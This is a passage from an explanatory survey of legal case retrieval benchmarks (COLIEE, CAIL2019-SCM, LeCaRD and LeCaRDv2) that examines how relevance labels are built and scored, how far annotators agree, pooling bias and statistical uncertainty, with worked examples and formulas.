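Ordinary precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.29. Extended Precision is 3/4, because only Z counts as wrong. Coverage is 2/3, because the results include the credibility precedent and Y leads to the one on state protection, but nothing leads to the one on interpreting. X improves Extended Precision but not Coverage, because the system had already found the precedent that X cites.

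A system could now do well on Extended Precision by returning many near-duplicates. Ten more cases like X would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.93, although a lawyer would learn little from the twelfth case on credibility. The paper addresses this with Coverage, which counts each noticed case only once and so would stay at 2/3 until the system found a way to the interpreting case. The paper predicts that Coverage will encourage systems to cover different issues, and even to return fewer near-duplicates than they do now.

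Coverage gives no credit for near-duplicates, but it does not penalise them. The paper reports the two measures separately, whereas a competition usually needs a single ranking. If COLIEE combined them in a harmonic mean, as it does with precision and recall, the ten extra cases would raise the score from 0.71 to 0.78. An organiser could prevent this by giving credit only for the first case that leads to each precedent. Coverage also favours long judgments. A case that cites sixty others may lead to all three precedents, but the lawyer would still have to work out which three of the sixty mattered.

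When Sekiguchi and Yoshioka applied their measures to the best system of 2025, Extended Precision rose with the number of coupled cases, but Coverage was only modestly higher than ordinary recall. The system had returned many cases related to the precedents it had already found, but few that led to the others. Even with more generous labels, it missed many of the issues on which the judges had cited authority. Sekiguchi and Yoshioka suspect that the present scoring contributes to this, because teams that fear losing precision return fewer cases and so miss the noticed cases that look least like the query. They also suggest no longer using coupled cases as examples of irrelevant cases in training, because this practice may train a system to reject the similarities it should look for.

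### How many wrong answers would a lawyer accept?

Woo and colleagues built a dataset of 91,086 passages from Supreme Court briefs and 24,525 candidate cases. Their best system put the hidden case among its first five results only 31.5% of the time. An author with legal training reviewed 40 passages on which both BM25 and ColBERT had failed. For over 75% of these passages, both systems had returned at least one case on the same topic as the hidden one. All five results were on that topic for 15 of the 40 passages with BM25 and for 17 with ColBERT.

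A match on topic is weak evidence that a returned case was relevant, because a topic here is as broad as trademark law or civil procedure. The reviewer also considered whether a lawyer could plausibly have cited one of the returned cases for the same point. Both systems had found such a case for only two of the 40 passages. The review was small and done by one person, but it suggests that most failures in this dataset were real. Some passages had too little information to identify the missing case. One had only 167 characters and contained little more than a statement that the missing case was consistent with the lawyer's argument.

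These results do not carry over directly to COLIEE. A passage from a brief makes a specific point, so few cases will fit it, whereas a COLIEE query is an entire judgment with several issues, so more cases can be relevant to at least one of them. But the review shows how much the answer depends on the standard for relevance. Most of the failures would become successes if any case on the right topic counted as correct, but very few would if the case had to be a usable substitute.

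### Labels for paragraphs

Much of the uncertainty arises because the label covers a whole judgment, when the judge may have needed only one paragraph of it. In an example from *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a court had cited page 364 of a securities case for the point that statements must be read in context. The researchers changed the page number to 371, where the judgment describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City, and GPT-5 accepted the altered citation. A benchmark that labels whole cases could not have detected this mistake, because the cited case was still the right one.

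Rampisela and colleagues use the page and paragraph references that courts supply. *Bosman*, the Court of Justice's ruling on football transfers, deals with at least four legal issues, including whether the rules on free movement bind private bodies and how far back the ruling applies. A court that cites *Bosman* usually gives the paragraph. The dataset can test whether a system finds the cited case or the exact paragraph. The paragraph test has 14,504 queries from judgments of 2022 to 2025. Its 593,877 candidate paragraphs all date from before 2022, so no system can return a passage that did not exist when the query was written. Each query has an average of 1.61 correct paragraphs.

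Two legal experts validated a small part of the data. They judged whether each paragraph in the first ten results of a neural search contained the rule in the citing paragraph, either word for word or in a different or expanded form. A paragraph counts as relevant only if both experts said yes. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

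The development data, which researchers use to adjust their systems, contain 409 pairs of paragraphs that both experts accepted. The courts had cited only 78 of them, so the other 331, or 81%, would have counted as errors if citations were the only labels. This is better evidence of missing labels than the coupled cases, because lawyers read the paragraphs. But the 81% figure probably overstates the problem for benchmarks in general, since the Court of Justice repeats its rules in nearly identical words and the experts saw only paragraphs that a search had already ranked highly.

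A related test shows why similar wording cannot identify the cited paragraph. For 69 queries, Rampisela and colleagues measured how much of the query's wording appeared in the same order in each candidate paragraph. For about 67% of them, the closest match was a paragraph that neither the court nor the experts had marked as relevant. Many of these may be paragraphs that repeat the same rule but that no expert had looked at.

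Missing labels do less harm if they lower every system's score by a similar amount. Rampisela and colleagues compared four word-matching methods on queries with only citation labels and on queries that also had expert labels. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing correct results near the top of the first ten. When searching for paragraphs, the methods scored 0.54 to 0.57 on the first group and 0.60 to 0.63 on the second, and they ranked in the same order on both. This supports using citations to rank similar systems, even if the scores themselves are too low. But the two groups contained different queries, and all four methods count shared words. A system that can find the right rule when it is worded differently from the query might lose more from missing labels than these methods do.

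## How is CAIL2019-SCM built, and what does "more similar" mean in it?

Each triplet in CAIL2019-SCM contains a case A and two candidates, B and C. Legal professionals compared both candidates with A, so the answer key can't miss a useful case because a judge didn't cite it. But their label is only the letter of the more similar candidate, and Xiao and colleagues never define "similar".

### From loan judgments to triplets

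Xiao and colleagues took their judgments from China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public database, and kept only disputes over private lending. Even within this category most cases have little in common, and it makes no sense to ask which of two unrelated cases is closer to a third. They therefore began by annotating nine elements of each loan:

- whether the lender and the borrower are people, companies or other organisations;
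- the type of guarantee, such as a guarantor, a mortgage or a pledge;
- what the borrower wanted the money for;
- whether it was an ordinary loan or a transferred one;
- how the parties calculated interest;
- the interest rate, in bands of up to 24%, 24 to 36%, and above 36%;
- how the lender delivered the money;
- how the borrower repaid it, if at all;
- what contract, receipt or message records the loan.

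Some of these matter a lot legally. The interest bands, for example, follow the Supreme People's Court's lending rules of the time, under which courts enforced rates up to 24% a year and treated any interest above 36% as void. Others, such as whether the loan was made in cash or by bank transfer, matter mainly when someone has to prove the loan happened.

The next step was to pick cases that resembled each other, using the elements and tf-idf, an older relative of BM25. In its usual form, tf-idf gives each word *t* in a document *D* the weight

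$$w_{t,D}=f_{t,D}\cdot\ln\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where the symbols mean the same as in the BM25 formula. Two documents are similar if the same words have high weights in both. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they measured the similarity of elements, how they combined it with tf-idf, or how similar two cases had to be.

At least three legal professionals then annotated each document and triplet "to reach an agreement". The organisers divided the resulting 8,964 triplets among the stages of the competition.

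| Part of the dataset | Triplets |
|---|---|
| Small training set | 500 |
| Small test set | 326 |
| Large training set | 5,102 |
| Large validation set | 1,500 |
| Large test set | 1,536 |

The published baselines use only the three large sets. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether a judgment can appear in more than one triplet, or in both the training and test data. The triplets contain 26,892 slots for judgments, so some reuse would not be surprising. If reuse is common, a system may be tested on judgments it was trained on.

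### What a label can and cannot record

Suppose that in case A, a man lends money to a friend, and the friend's cousin signs the IOU below the friend's name without stating why. The friend does not repay the loan, so the lender sues the cousin as guarantor. The cousin says he signed only as a witness. The table compares this invented case with two others.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
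| Lender | A friend | A friend | The borrower's employer, a company |
| Purpose | Opening a restaurant | Opening a restaurant | Medical bills |
| Interest | 24% a year | 24% a year | None |
| Delivery | Bank transfer | Bank transfer | Cash |
| Record of the loan | IOU | IOU | Receipt |
| Repayment | None | Part | None |
| What the court must decide | Is someone who signs without stating a role a guarantor? | Did a payment of 30,000 yuan reduce the principal or cover interest? | Is someone who signs without stating a role a guarantor? |

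B matches A on five of the first six rows, and the two fact descriptions would share much of their wording. C matches A on only one of those rows, but it raises the same legal question. The choice between B and C would depend on whether the legal professionals compared the terms of the loans or the disputes, as with the brother-in-law's loan in the first section.

Whichever they chose, the label would not show why. They could choose "B" because of the interest rate, the friendship or the restaurant, and "C" because of the signature or merely because neither borrower repaid anything. A system trained on thousands of such labels has to infer the reasons too.

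None of the nine elements records what the parties disagreed about, although the Supreme People's Court's definition of a similar case includes disputed points and issues of law. The selection step would probably also have passed over C, because it shares few words and few elements with A. Triplets in which one candidate is closer to A in wording and the other is closer in legal question may therefore be rare in the dataset, even though they would be the best test of legal understanding.

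The nearest thing to a definition came a year later, when Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2020), from the same group at Tsinghua University, wrote in their survey *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* that legal professionals think the elements define the similarity of cases in this dataset. They credited this to the 2019 paper, which only assumes that cases with similar elements are "quite similar". Even the stronger claim doesn't specify how much each element counts. If B has the same type of guarantee as A and C falls in the same interest band as A, the annotator still has to decide which element matters more.

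Other researchers have found similarity in civil cases hard to specify. *Enhancing Criminal Case Matching through Diverse Legal Factors* (2024) compares criminal cases on several legal factors. The researchers did not extend the method to civil disputes because they found defining such factors there "challenging and ambiguous". *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance* (2025) uses eCAIL, a related dataset on private lending that avoids this difficulty by basing each label on the number of tags two cases share. Anyone can reproduce such a label, but it doesn't account for which tags matter to the dispute.

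### How far did the lawyers agree?

Xiao and colleagues publish no agreement rate, and "to reach an agreement" could mean several things. The annotators may have discussed each triplet until they agreed. The organisers may have kept only the triplets on which all three gave the same answer, or they may have taken a majority vote. Three people choosing between two answers always produce a majority, even if they choose at random.

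The difference affects what counts as a good score. Suppose that each lawyer, working alone, picks the better answer 70% of the time. A majority of three would be right for 78% of the triplets. If the organisers kept only the triplets on which all three lawyers agreed, they would discard 63% of the triplets, and 93% of the remaining labels would be right. A system that always found the better answer would score 78% on the first dataset and 93% on the second. The best published systems score about 75%, so they could be close to the highest score the labels allow or far below it. Xiao and colleagues also do not report how well a lawyer who had not seen the labels would do on the test set.

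They also publish no reasons for the labels, though later work has tried to supply them. Tsinghua University's *Technological evaluation* lists "interpretable similar case matching" among the eight tasks of CAIL 2022. *An interpretability framework for Similar case matching* (2023) says that earlier research left matches largely unexplained, and proposes a system that explains its own. *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance* compares against IOT-Match, a method that learns from cases in which people have marked the important sentences and linked them to their counterparts in the other case. Labels like these could be used to check whether a system chose C because of the signature, but they take much more work to produce than a single letter.

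### One kind of dispute, and only its facts

Every case concerns a private loan, so recognising the area of law doesn't help a system. This makes the task harder than picking a loan case out of a mixed collection, and in one way more useful, since lawyers usually have to choose among cases that are already on the right subject. But a system can do well by learning which details of a loan tend to go with the labels, and its score doesn't show whether it could compare two divorces or two workplace injuries.

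The format leaves out other parts of a lawyer's work. A system must always choose one of two candidates, and cannot answer that both are equally good or that neither is useful. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that succeeds on triplets could also rank every case in a database. That would be a different test, because the organisers had already done the searching when they chose B and C.

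The system receives only the facts, without the legal question as the court framed it, the statutes the court applied, or the result, so it cannot determine whether the court treated two similar loans alike.

The facts are also not a neutral record of what happened before the trial. COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)* says that the descriptions in the competition's first dataset, which came from the same website, are taken from finished judgments and may be incomplete or partial. In the invented case A, a judge who has decided that the cousin was only a witness may write that he "signed as a witness", which puts the answer to the disputed question into the facts. A lawyer with a new client has only the two conflicting accounts.

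### The first results

Xiao and colleagues tested three baselines with the same overall design, a Siamese network. One encoder turns the facts of A, B and C into vectors *h<sub>A</sub>*, *h<sub>B</sub>* and *h<sub>C</sub>*. The system then computes a score for each candidate *j*,

$$s(A,j)=h_A^{\top}W\,h_j$$

where *W* is a grid of numbers adjusted during training, and chooses the candidate with the higher score. Only the encoder differs. The CNN looks for short runs of words, and the LSTM reads the words in order while keeping a running summary. BERT had already learned general Chinese from Wikipedia before it saw any loan cases.

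On the test set, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy, the CNN reached 69.53%, the LSTM 68.00% and BERT 67.32%. The best listed team, AlphaCourt, reached 72.66%.

A test set of 1,536 triplets is a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different figures. For an accuracy *p* on *n* triplets, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{1536}}\approx0.012$$

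or 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67.7% to 72.3%. All of these systems are clearly better than guessing, but the order of the baselines means little. The CNN beat BERT by 34 triplets, or 2.2 points. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. It is smaller if they tend to fail on the same triplets, which Xiao and colleagues do not report.

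AlphaCourt's 3.1-point lead over the CNN on the test set is just under two standard errors, on the same assumption. Its 7.8-point lead on the validation set is very unlikely to be due to chance, although teams may have tuned their systems on those triplets. The three listed teams' test scores span 0.85 points, or 13 triplets.

The baselines scored lower on the validation set than on the test set, by 7.3 points for the CNN, 6.0 for the LSTM and 5.4 for BERT. These gaps are three to four standard errors, so the validation triplets were probably harder or had less consistent labels. When Zhong and colleagues tested five neural networks in 2020, the two with the best test scores (69.9% each) had the lowest validation scores (62.5% and 62.7%). BERT had the highest validation score of the five but came fourth on the test set.

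The order of the answers also suggests a difference between the two sets. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2020), who developed the LFESM system in *Legal Feature Enhanced Semantic Matching Network for Similar Case Matching*, report in their code notes how often each letter is correct. B is the answer for 50.9% of the training triplets, 52.3% of the test triplets and 55.8% of the validation triplets. The training and test figures are consistent with random ordering, but random ordering of the 1,500 validation triplets would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 100,000 attempts. A system that knows which candidate came first could exploit the imbalance, but the three Siamese baselines could not, because they score B and C in the same way. Hong and colleagues trained on every triplet twice, swapping B and C the second time, which made the two letters equally common as answers.

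JD Tech Talk's *Legal Case Similarity Competition at CCL 2019*, a competitor's account, describes the data differently, saying that B is always the closer case. The organisers may have shuffled the files at some point, or the article may just use B to mean the right answer. The article is not a careful source, since it puts its author's team in both third and seventh place.

Xiao and colleagues attributed the low scores to systems making too little use of legal knowledge, but their results do not test this explanation. Inconsistent labels and a training set of only 5,102 triplets would also lower scores, and the length of the cases may have done so too. *Lawformer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found that the fact descriptions in Chinese criminal and civil cases average 1,260 tokens and that 64% of them exceed 512, the most that BERT can process. If the loan cases are similarly long, the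 input to BERT left out the end of many of them, where the guarantee or the repayments may come up. The Lawformer model can process 4,096 tokens, but its developers tested it on LeCaRD, a dataset in which lawyers graded relevance, not on these triplets.

### Figures that do not match

The 2019 paper's abstract reports 711 teams in "this year's competition", while its introduction reports 247 for CAIL2019-SCM. The larger number may cover all three tasks of the 2019 competition, although the abstract mentions no other task.

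The paper also gives the best team's score as 71.88 in the text and 72.66 in the table. A weighted average would explain this. If the validation score counts for 30% and the test score for 70%, AlphaCourt gets

$$0.3\times70.07+0.7\times72.66=71.88$$

The same weights put the other two teams in the table's order, with "backward" at 70.59 and "11.2 yuan" at 70.47. On test scores alone, "11.2 yuan" would be ahead. The paper doesn't mention such a formula, but the fit is too close to dismiss as coincidence.

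The third discrepancy matters most for anyone who quotes the paper. Xiao and colleagues write that the best team, AlphaCourt, scored about 20 points above the baseline. In their table, its lead over the three baselines is 3.1 to 5.3 points on the test set and 7.8 to 8.1 on the validation set. They may have had a simpler baseline in mind. Zhong and colleagues later reported 53.3% for plain tf-idf, which is 19.4 points below AlphaCourt's score.

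Tf-idf scores only one point better than answering B every time, but this is weak evidence that shared words matter little to legal similarity, because the organisers had used tf-idf to choose the cases. Both candidates in a triplet are therefore likely to share many words with A, which removes most of the difference that tf-idf could have used. The same selection should have narrowed the differences in elements too, leaving the label to depend on whatever differences remained.

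### Results since the competition

Most later systems add legal elements to a neural network, which competitors had already begun to do in 2019. JD Tech Talk reports that the top-ranked team extracted legal elements. Dong Bo's slides *案件文本分析* ("Case text analysis", 2020), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, describe an approach that used the types of plaintiff and defendant, the kind of guarantee and the interest alongside tf-idf and the length of the text. The length of a judgment has no bearing on whether two loans are alike, so if that feature helped, part of the gain came from a shortcut.

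LFESM reached 74.15% on the test set, 8.6 points more than the BERT baseline that Hong and colleagues ran themselves. A second set of slides by Dong, *法律文本可解释性研究* ("Research on the interpretability of legal texts", 2020), describes what appears to be the same method. The method uses hand-written rules to find facts such as the number and type of the parties, and joins them to the text before making a prediction. LFESM also compares the texts in a more elaborate way than the baseline does, so the gain can't be attributed to the legal features alone.

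In *面向借贷案件的相似案例匹配模型* ("Similar Case Matching Model for Lending Cases"), Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) extracted elements such as the form of delivery and the type of borrower, and improved on LFESM by 1.05 points. *Legal Document Similarity Matching Based on Ensemble Learning* (2024) combines a network that learns from relative similarity with one that makes a yes-or-no judgement. It reports 74.53%, which it describes as better than all existing methods.

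| System | Source | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering B | Calculated | 55.8 | 52.3 |
| tf-idf | Zhong and colleagues | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| BERT | Xiao and colleagues | 61.93 | 67.32 |
| LSTM | Xiao and colleagues | 62.00 | 68.00 |
| CNN | Xiao and colleagues | 62.27 | 69.53 |
| AlphaCourt | Xiao and colleagues | 70.07 | 72.66 |
| LFESM | Hong and colleagues | 70.01 | 74.15 |
| Ensemble | *Legal Document Similarity Matching Based on Ensemble Learning* | – | 74.53 |
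| LFESM's score plus 1.05 | Cao and colleagues | – | 75.20 (calculated) |

The last figure assumes that Cao and colleagues measured their gain from LFESM's published score. If they did, their system beat the one that claimed the record in the same year by only ten triplets, well within the sampling error. Scores rose by about 2.5 points in the five years between AlphaCourt and the system at the top of the table. Reruns of the same type of model can differ by as much. Xiao and colleagues reported 69.53% for the CNN, Zhong and colleagues reported 69.9%, and Hong and colleagues reported 67.25%.

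It is also unclear what the added elements contribute. The form of delivery and the type of borrower are both on the organisers' list of nine attributes, so a system that extracts them recovers part of the scheme the organisers used to choose the cases, and perhaps part of what the annotators had in mind. This is better than relying on text length, because these are legal attributes, but the system still does not have to work out which attribute the dispute depended on.

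Large language models did badly in the one test that covers several of them. *LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a set of 14 Chinese legal tasks, uses 260 of the triplets, all with cases of no more than about 2,000 characters. The models had to choose which case was more similar to A and answer with only a letter, so they could not reason in writing first. The prompt did not explain what "similar" meant. GPT-4 was right 56.9% of the time, and ChatGPT and ChatGLM, a smaller Chinese model, were each right 55.0% of the time.

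The other statistics that Dai and colleagues publish show how the models got these scores. ChatGLM's answers had zero correlation with the labels. Its accuracy and F1 are exactly what a system would get by giving the same letter every time, if that letter was correct for 143 of the 260 triplets. Given that split, the published statistics imply that GPT-4 chose the more common answer for 245 triplets and ChatGPT for 234. GPT-4 got only five more triplets right than a program that always chose that answer. That is a difference of about two percentage points, and the standard error for so few triplets is about three. These scores mostly measure a preference for one letter, and Dai and colleagues do not report swapping B and C to correct for it.

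Several models trained specially for Chinese law scored close to zero because they gave almost no usable answers. Out of 260 triplets, ChatLaw and LaWGPT gave a usable answer for none, and HanFei for one. Another legal model, wisdomInterrogatory, answered 171 and got 101 of them (59%) right. That is a higher rate than GPT-4's, although it may have answered the easier ones. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models are so much more capable that these results can't be used to predict their scores.

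## What changes when lawyers grade relevance directly?

Each label in CAIL2019-SCM records which of two cases is closer to a third, but not whether either would be useful to a lawyer. In LeCaRD and LeCaRDv2, two Chinese datasets of criminal cases, lawyers grade each candidate case separately on a four-step scale, following written criteria. This makes the meaning of "relevant" much clearer, but careful lawyers still disagree over the grades, and they have graded only a tiny part of the collection.

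### LeCaRD

*LeCaRD* (2021) presents 107 query cases from published criminal judgments, each with 100 candidates. Chinese judgments do not normally cite earlier cases, so the developers could not use citations as labels, and their legal team wrote grading criteria instead. Each query contains only the facts of a case, while the candidates are whole judgments.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale. Graders compare the material facts, such as who did what to whom, where and with what result. They also compare the legal facts, meaning how the law evaluates those events, including what the defendant intended, whether the victim was at fault and whether the act caused the harm. A candidate gets one point for relevant material facts and two for relevant legal facts, so grades run from 0 to 3.

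A case with the same legal character therefore ranks above one with the same story. In the sample query on the LeCaRD code page, a man finds a bank card that someone left in a cash machine, with the account still logged in, and withdraws 6,500 yuan. The file lists two possible charges, fraud and credit card fraud. *Understanding Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which the defendant used a stolen card. Under Chinese law, a theft case is more relevant to that example than a credit card fraud case, although the fraud case probably shares more words with the query.

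Grades also allow a finer score than right or wrong. The usual measure is nDCG, which in one common version is

$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_i g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the grade of the case at position *i*. If a system ranks three cases with grades 3, 0 and 2, the sum is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order gives 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26, so nDCG is 0.94.

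These scores can overstate a system's performance. The code page reports 0.888 for BM25 over the first 30 results, but the system only had to reorder the 30 graded candidates, so it could not miss a relevant case. If ten of the 30 were relevant, all with the same grade, a random order would score 0.67 on average.

### What LeCaRDv2 added

*LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) draws 800 queries and 55,192 candidates from 4.3 million criminal judgments. Of the queries, 600 are ordinary cases, twelve for each of the 50 most frequent charges. To vary the difficulty, Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the charge from the facts. For each charge, they chose six cases that the model predicted correctly and six that it predicted wrongly, with half of each six predicted at high confidence and half at low confidence. Another 100 queries are appeals and retrials, sampled from charges that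 courts often change, and the last 100 contain keywords that suggest a dispute over procedure.

LeCaRDv2 calls the original criteria too narrow because they covered only the facts. Two thefts may have similar facts but lead to different sentences, for instance because one thief confessed. LeCaRDv2 therefore has separate grades for three aspects of relevance.

| Aspect | Grade 2 if only these are similar | Grade 3 if only these are similar |
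|---|---|---|
| Characterization: what crime is it, if any? | Key circumstances (the events) | Key elements (their legal description) |
| Penalty: what affects the sentence? | The offender's age, record and conduct afterwards | How the offender committed the crime, and the harm |
| Procedure: did the authorities follow the rules? | The facts of the procedural dispute | The procedural issue, such as illegal evidence |

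A candidate gets 4 if both are similar, 1 if neither is, and 0 if the aspect does not arise. The characterization scale is essentially the old LeCaRD scale. The aspects also correspond to reasons for searching. Shao and others (2023) list five such reasons in a taxonomy they checked against interviews and search logs: characterization, penalty, procedure, finding a particular case, and interest.

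Graders then give an overall grade: irrelevant, somewhat irrelevant, fairly relevant or highly relevant. Li and colleagues told them to weigh all three aspects together, following the Supreme People's Court's guidance on similar cases, and gave them two worked examples, but otherwise left the grade to their judgement. This is closer to how lawyers work than adding up points. However, because there is no formula, nobody can recompute the overall grade from the grades for the three aspects.

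### A theft that lawyers could grade differently

Suppose that in the query case, a man takes a phone worth 2,500 yuan from the pocket of a sleeping train passenger. He has a previous conviction for theft, and he gives himself up the next day. In the candidate case, a waitress with a clean record takes 2,500 yuan from her employer's unlocked desk, and she also gives herself up.

| | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 |
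|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 4: both secretly took something of the same value, without force | 3: both are thefts, but picking a stranger's pocket is not much like taking an employer's cash |
| Penalty | 3: similar method and loss, but only one has a record | 2: different methods, but both gave themselves up |
| Procedure | 0: nobody disputes it | 0: nobody disputes it |
| Overall | Highly relevant | Fairly relevant |

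On the original LeCaRD scale, one lawyer would give a 3 and the other a 2. Both have read the cases correctly but disagree about how broadly to describe the events, much as readers of the ginger-beer case can disagree about how far its ruling extends.

A third lawyer could grade the candidate lower, as "somewhat irrelevant", if the dispute is about whether the amount taken was enough to make the act a crime. Under Article 264 of China's Criminal Law, pickpocketing is a crime whatever the amount, whereas taking money from a desk is normally a crime only if the amount exceeds a threshold. The amount could therefore decide the waitress's guilt but not the pickpocket's, so even the key elements of the two cases would differ.

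LeCaRDv2 has three people grade every candidate and uses their average. If the overall grades are numbered from 1 to 4, three lawyers who disagree can average 3, the same as three who all chose "fairly relevant". The average is less sensitive to one person's opinion, but it doesn't show which cases the lawyers disagreed about.

### How far did the graders agree?

The 41 graders specialised in criminal law and had passed China's national legal examination. They had several hours of training and then graded practice cases. The person who wrote the grading criteria, who has a doctorate in criminal law, corrected this practice work, and only graders who passed could continue. They saw the candidate cases in random order, so that position would not suggest relevance, and had to highlight the passages that influenced them.

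Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.519 for the overall grade. The formula for this chance-corrected measure of agreement is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers sort 100 cases into relevant and irrelevant. Both call 40 relevant and 35 irrelevant, lawyer 1 alone calls 15 relevant, and lawyer 2 alone calls 10 relevant. They agree on 75%. Lawyer 1 says "relevant" 55% of the time and lawyer 2 50%, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50, slightly below the LeCaRDv2 figure.

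Li and colleagues take their kappa of 0.519 as a sign of high quality, though by a common rule of thumb values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement. The figure is also hard to interpret with four grades because kappa, in its basic form, gives a disagreement between "fairly" and "highly" relevant the same weight as one between "irrelevant" and "highly relevant". It therefore does not show whether graders who disagreed were usually one grade apart or three.

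Kappa can also be very low when people nearly always agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether analyses of human rights cases contained particular reasoning steps. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Almost every step was present, so they would have agreed nearly as often by chance.

The pay is another reason to doubt the LeCaRDv2 grades. Li and colleagues paid $6.60 per task, which they describe as one query with 30 candidates, or 22 cents per candidate. The average case is several thousand characters long, and each needed four grades. At that rate, some graders may well have skimmed the cases.

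### Cases that no lawyer read

Grading every candidate for every query in LeCaRDv2 would take 44 million decisions. The developers instead used candidate pooling, in which search systems chose the cases the lawyers would see. *Enhancing Legal Case Retrieval via Scaling High-quality* (2024) points out that lawyers graded only 30 candidates per query in both LeCaRD and LeCaRDv2. In LeCaRD, the other 70 candidates per query count as irrelevant, although nobody graded them.

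Counting ungraded cases as irrelevant favours systems that resemble the ones that built the pool of cases for lawyers to grade. Suppose a new system returns ten cases, eight of them useful, but only three of the eight were in the pool. Its measured precision is 0.3. A system similar to the older ones also returns ten cases, of which only five are useful, but lawyers have graded all five, so it scores 0.5.

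LeCaRD's pool came from BM25, tf-idf and a third method that also matches words. A relevant case that described the same crime in different language had little chance of reaching a grader. To broaden the pool, Li and colleagues combined three kinds of search:

- BM25;
- dense retrieval with RoBERTa, a neural network that they trained further on legal text;
- a comparison of the articles of criminal law that the two judgments applied.

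The last method gives more weight to rarely used articles. An article *P* adds

$$\text{IPF}_P=\log\frac{\text{number of cases in the corpus}}{\text{number of cases that apply }P}$$

to the score of any case that shares it with the query. With natural logarithms and 4.3 million cases, sharing an article that a million cases apply adds 1.5, while sharing one that a thousand apply adds 8.4. This method can find a case with no distinctive words in common with the query. It also uses information that the competing systems lack, since their queries contain only the facts.

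The top 25 results from each method went into a pool of 100 cases, and most of the remaining places were filled by cases that several methods had found. Three prize-winning systems from the 2021 CAIL competition then ranked the pool, and Li and colleagues chose the final 30 from those rankings. This last step may have brought back some of the old bias, because the systems had been designed to rank LeCaRD's candidates, which came entirely from word matching.

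The 30 cases probably leave out some relevant ones. On average, 20.9 of the 30 (70%) were relevant, compared with 10.3 (34%) in LeCaRD. If the 30 had included nearly every relevant case, more of them would have been irrelevant.

The published scores also suggest some pooling bias. Without training on the dataset, BM25 found 62.6% of the relevant cases in its first 100 results, more than any other method. Among the general-purpose neural networks, RoBERTa found 37.5% and a similar BERT model found 11.7%. Li and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's lead over BERT to the way its developers trained it, but BM25 and a version of RoBERTa had also helped to choose which cases the lawyers graded. *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes BM25 as a strong baseline for legal search and tests improvements to it on LeCaRDv2. Part of BM25's strength on that dataset may come from the pool,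 which one could check by removing the relevant cases that only BM25 had contributed and scoring it again.

Some researchers avoid most of the ungraded cases by searching a smaller collection. *JUREX-4E* (2025) describes two common settings for LeCaRDv2, one with 1,390 candidates and one with about 55,000.

### Six senses of relevance

van Opijnen and Santos (2017), in *On the concept of relevance in legal information retrieval*, distinguish six senses of relevance and complain that designers of legal search concentrate too much on the algorithmic one. The table adds the benchmark labels that come closest to each.

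| Sense | What it compares | Closest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The text of the query and the text of the document | None, but it largely decides which cases the graders see |
| Topical | The subject of the request and of the document | LeCaRD's grades; CAIL2019-SCM's triplets |
| Bibliographical | The particular document requested and the one found | None |
| Cognitive | What the user needs to know and what the document offers | None |
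| Situational | The user's task and the document | COLIEE's citations; LeCaRDv2's overall grade, in part |
| Domain | The legal community's opinion and the document | Citations counted over many judgments |

A COLIEE label is mainly evidence of situational relevance, because a judge used the case to decide a dispute. It also reflects domain relevance, since a judge may cite a leading case because everyone does. Van Opijnen and Santos describe citations as ratings by the "legal crowd", but a COLIEE label records only one of those ratings and does not count the others.

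The LeCaRD graders had no client and no judgment to write, so they could compare the crimes but could not know whether a case would have changed anyone's argument. That effect on an argument is the core of the legal scholar Jon Bing's definition of relevance, which van Opijnen and Santos quote. LeCaRDv2 comes closer by including the sentence and the procedure, since a lawyer might need a case for either, but its graders still don't know which one a particular lawyer needs. In the theft example, the waitress's case could help with an argument about surrender but be useless on the law of pickpocketing.

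None of these benchmarks measures cognitive relevance. A tenth case on a settled point gets the same grade as the first, even if the lawyer has already read the other nine.

### How lawyers judge relevance

In *Exploration of Domain Relevance by Legal Professionals in Information Retrieval Systems*, Wiggers, Verberne and colleagues (2022) tested part of this framework on 43 users of a Dutch legal search engine: 23 practitioners, 14 information specialists and 6 scholars. For each of eleven pairs of search results, participants chose which should rank higher and explained why. The average split was 31 to 12, the closest 23 to 20 and the widest 40 to 3. At the average split, two randomly chosen participants would agree only 59% of the time.

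That is not much better than chance, but the researchers had avoided obvious choices by, for example, pairing a recent document with one from a higher court, and the participants saw only titles and summaries. Still, the format resembles a CAIL2019-SCM triplet, and the result shows how much competent lawyers can differ when they have to choose without being given a task.

Their reasons covered much more than subject matter. They mentioned the title 154 times, the type of document 68 times, its depth 59 times, its date 56 times and the level of the court 42 times. The three professional groups did not differ significantly. LeCaRD's criteria include neither the date nor the level of the court, although the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider both when they search.

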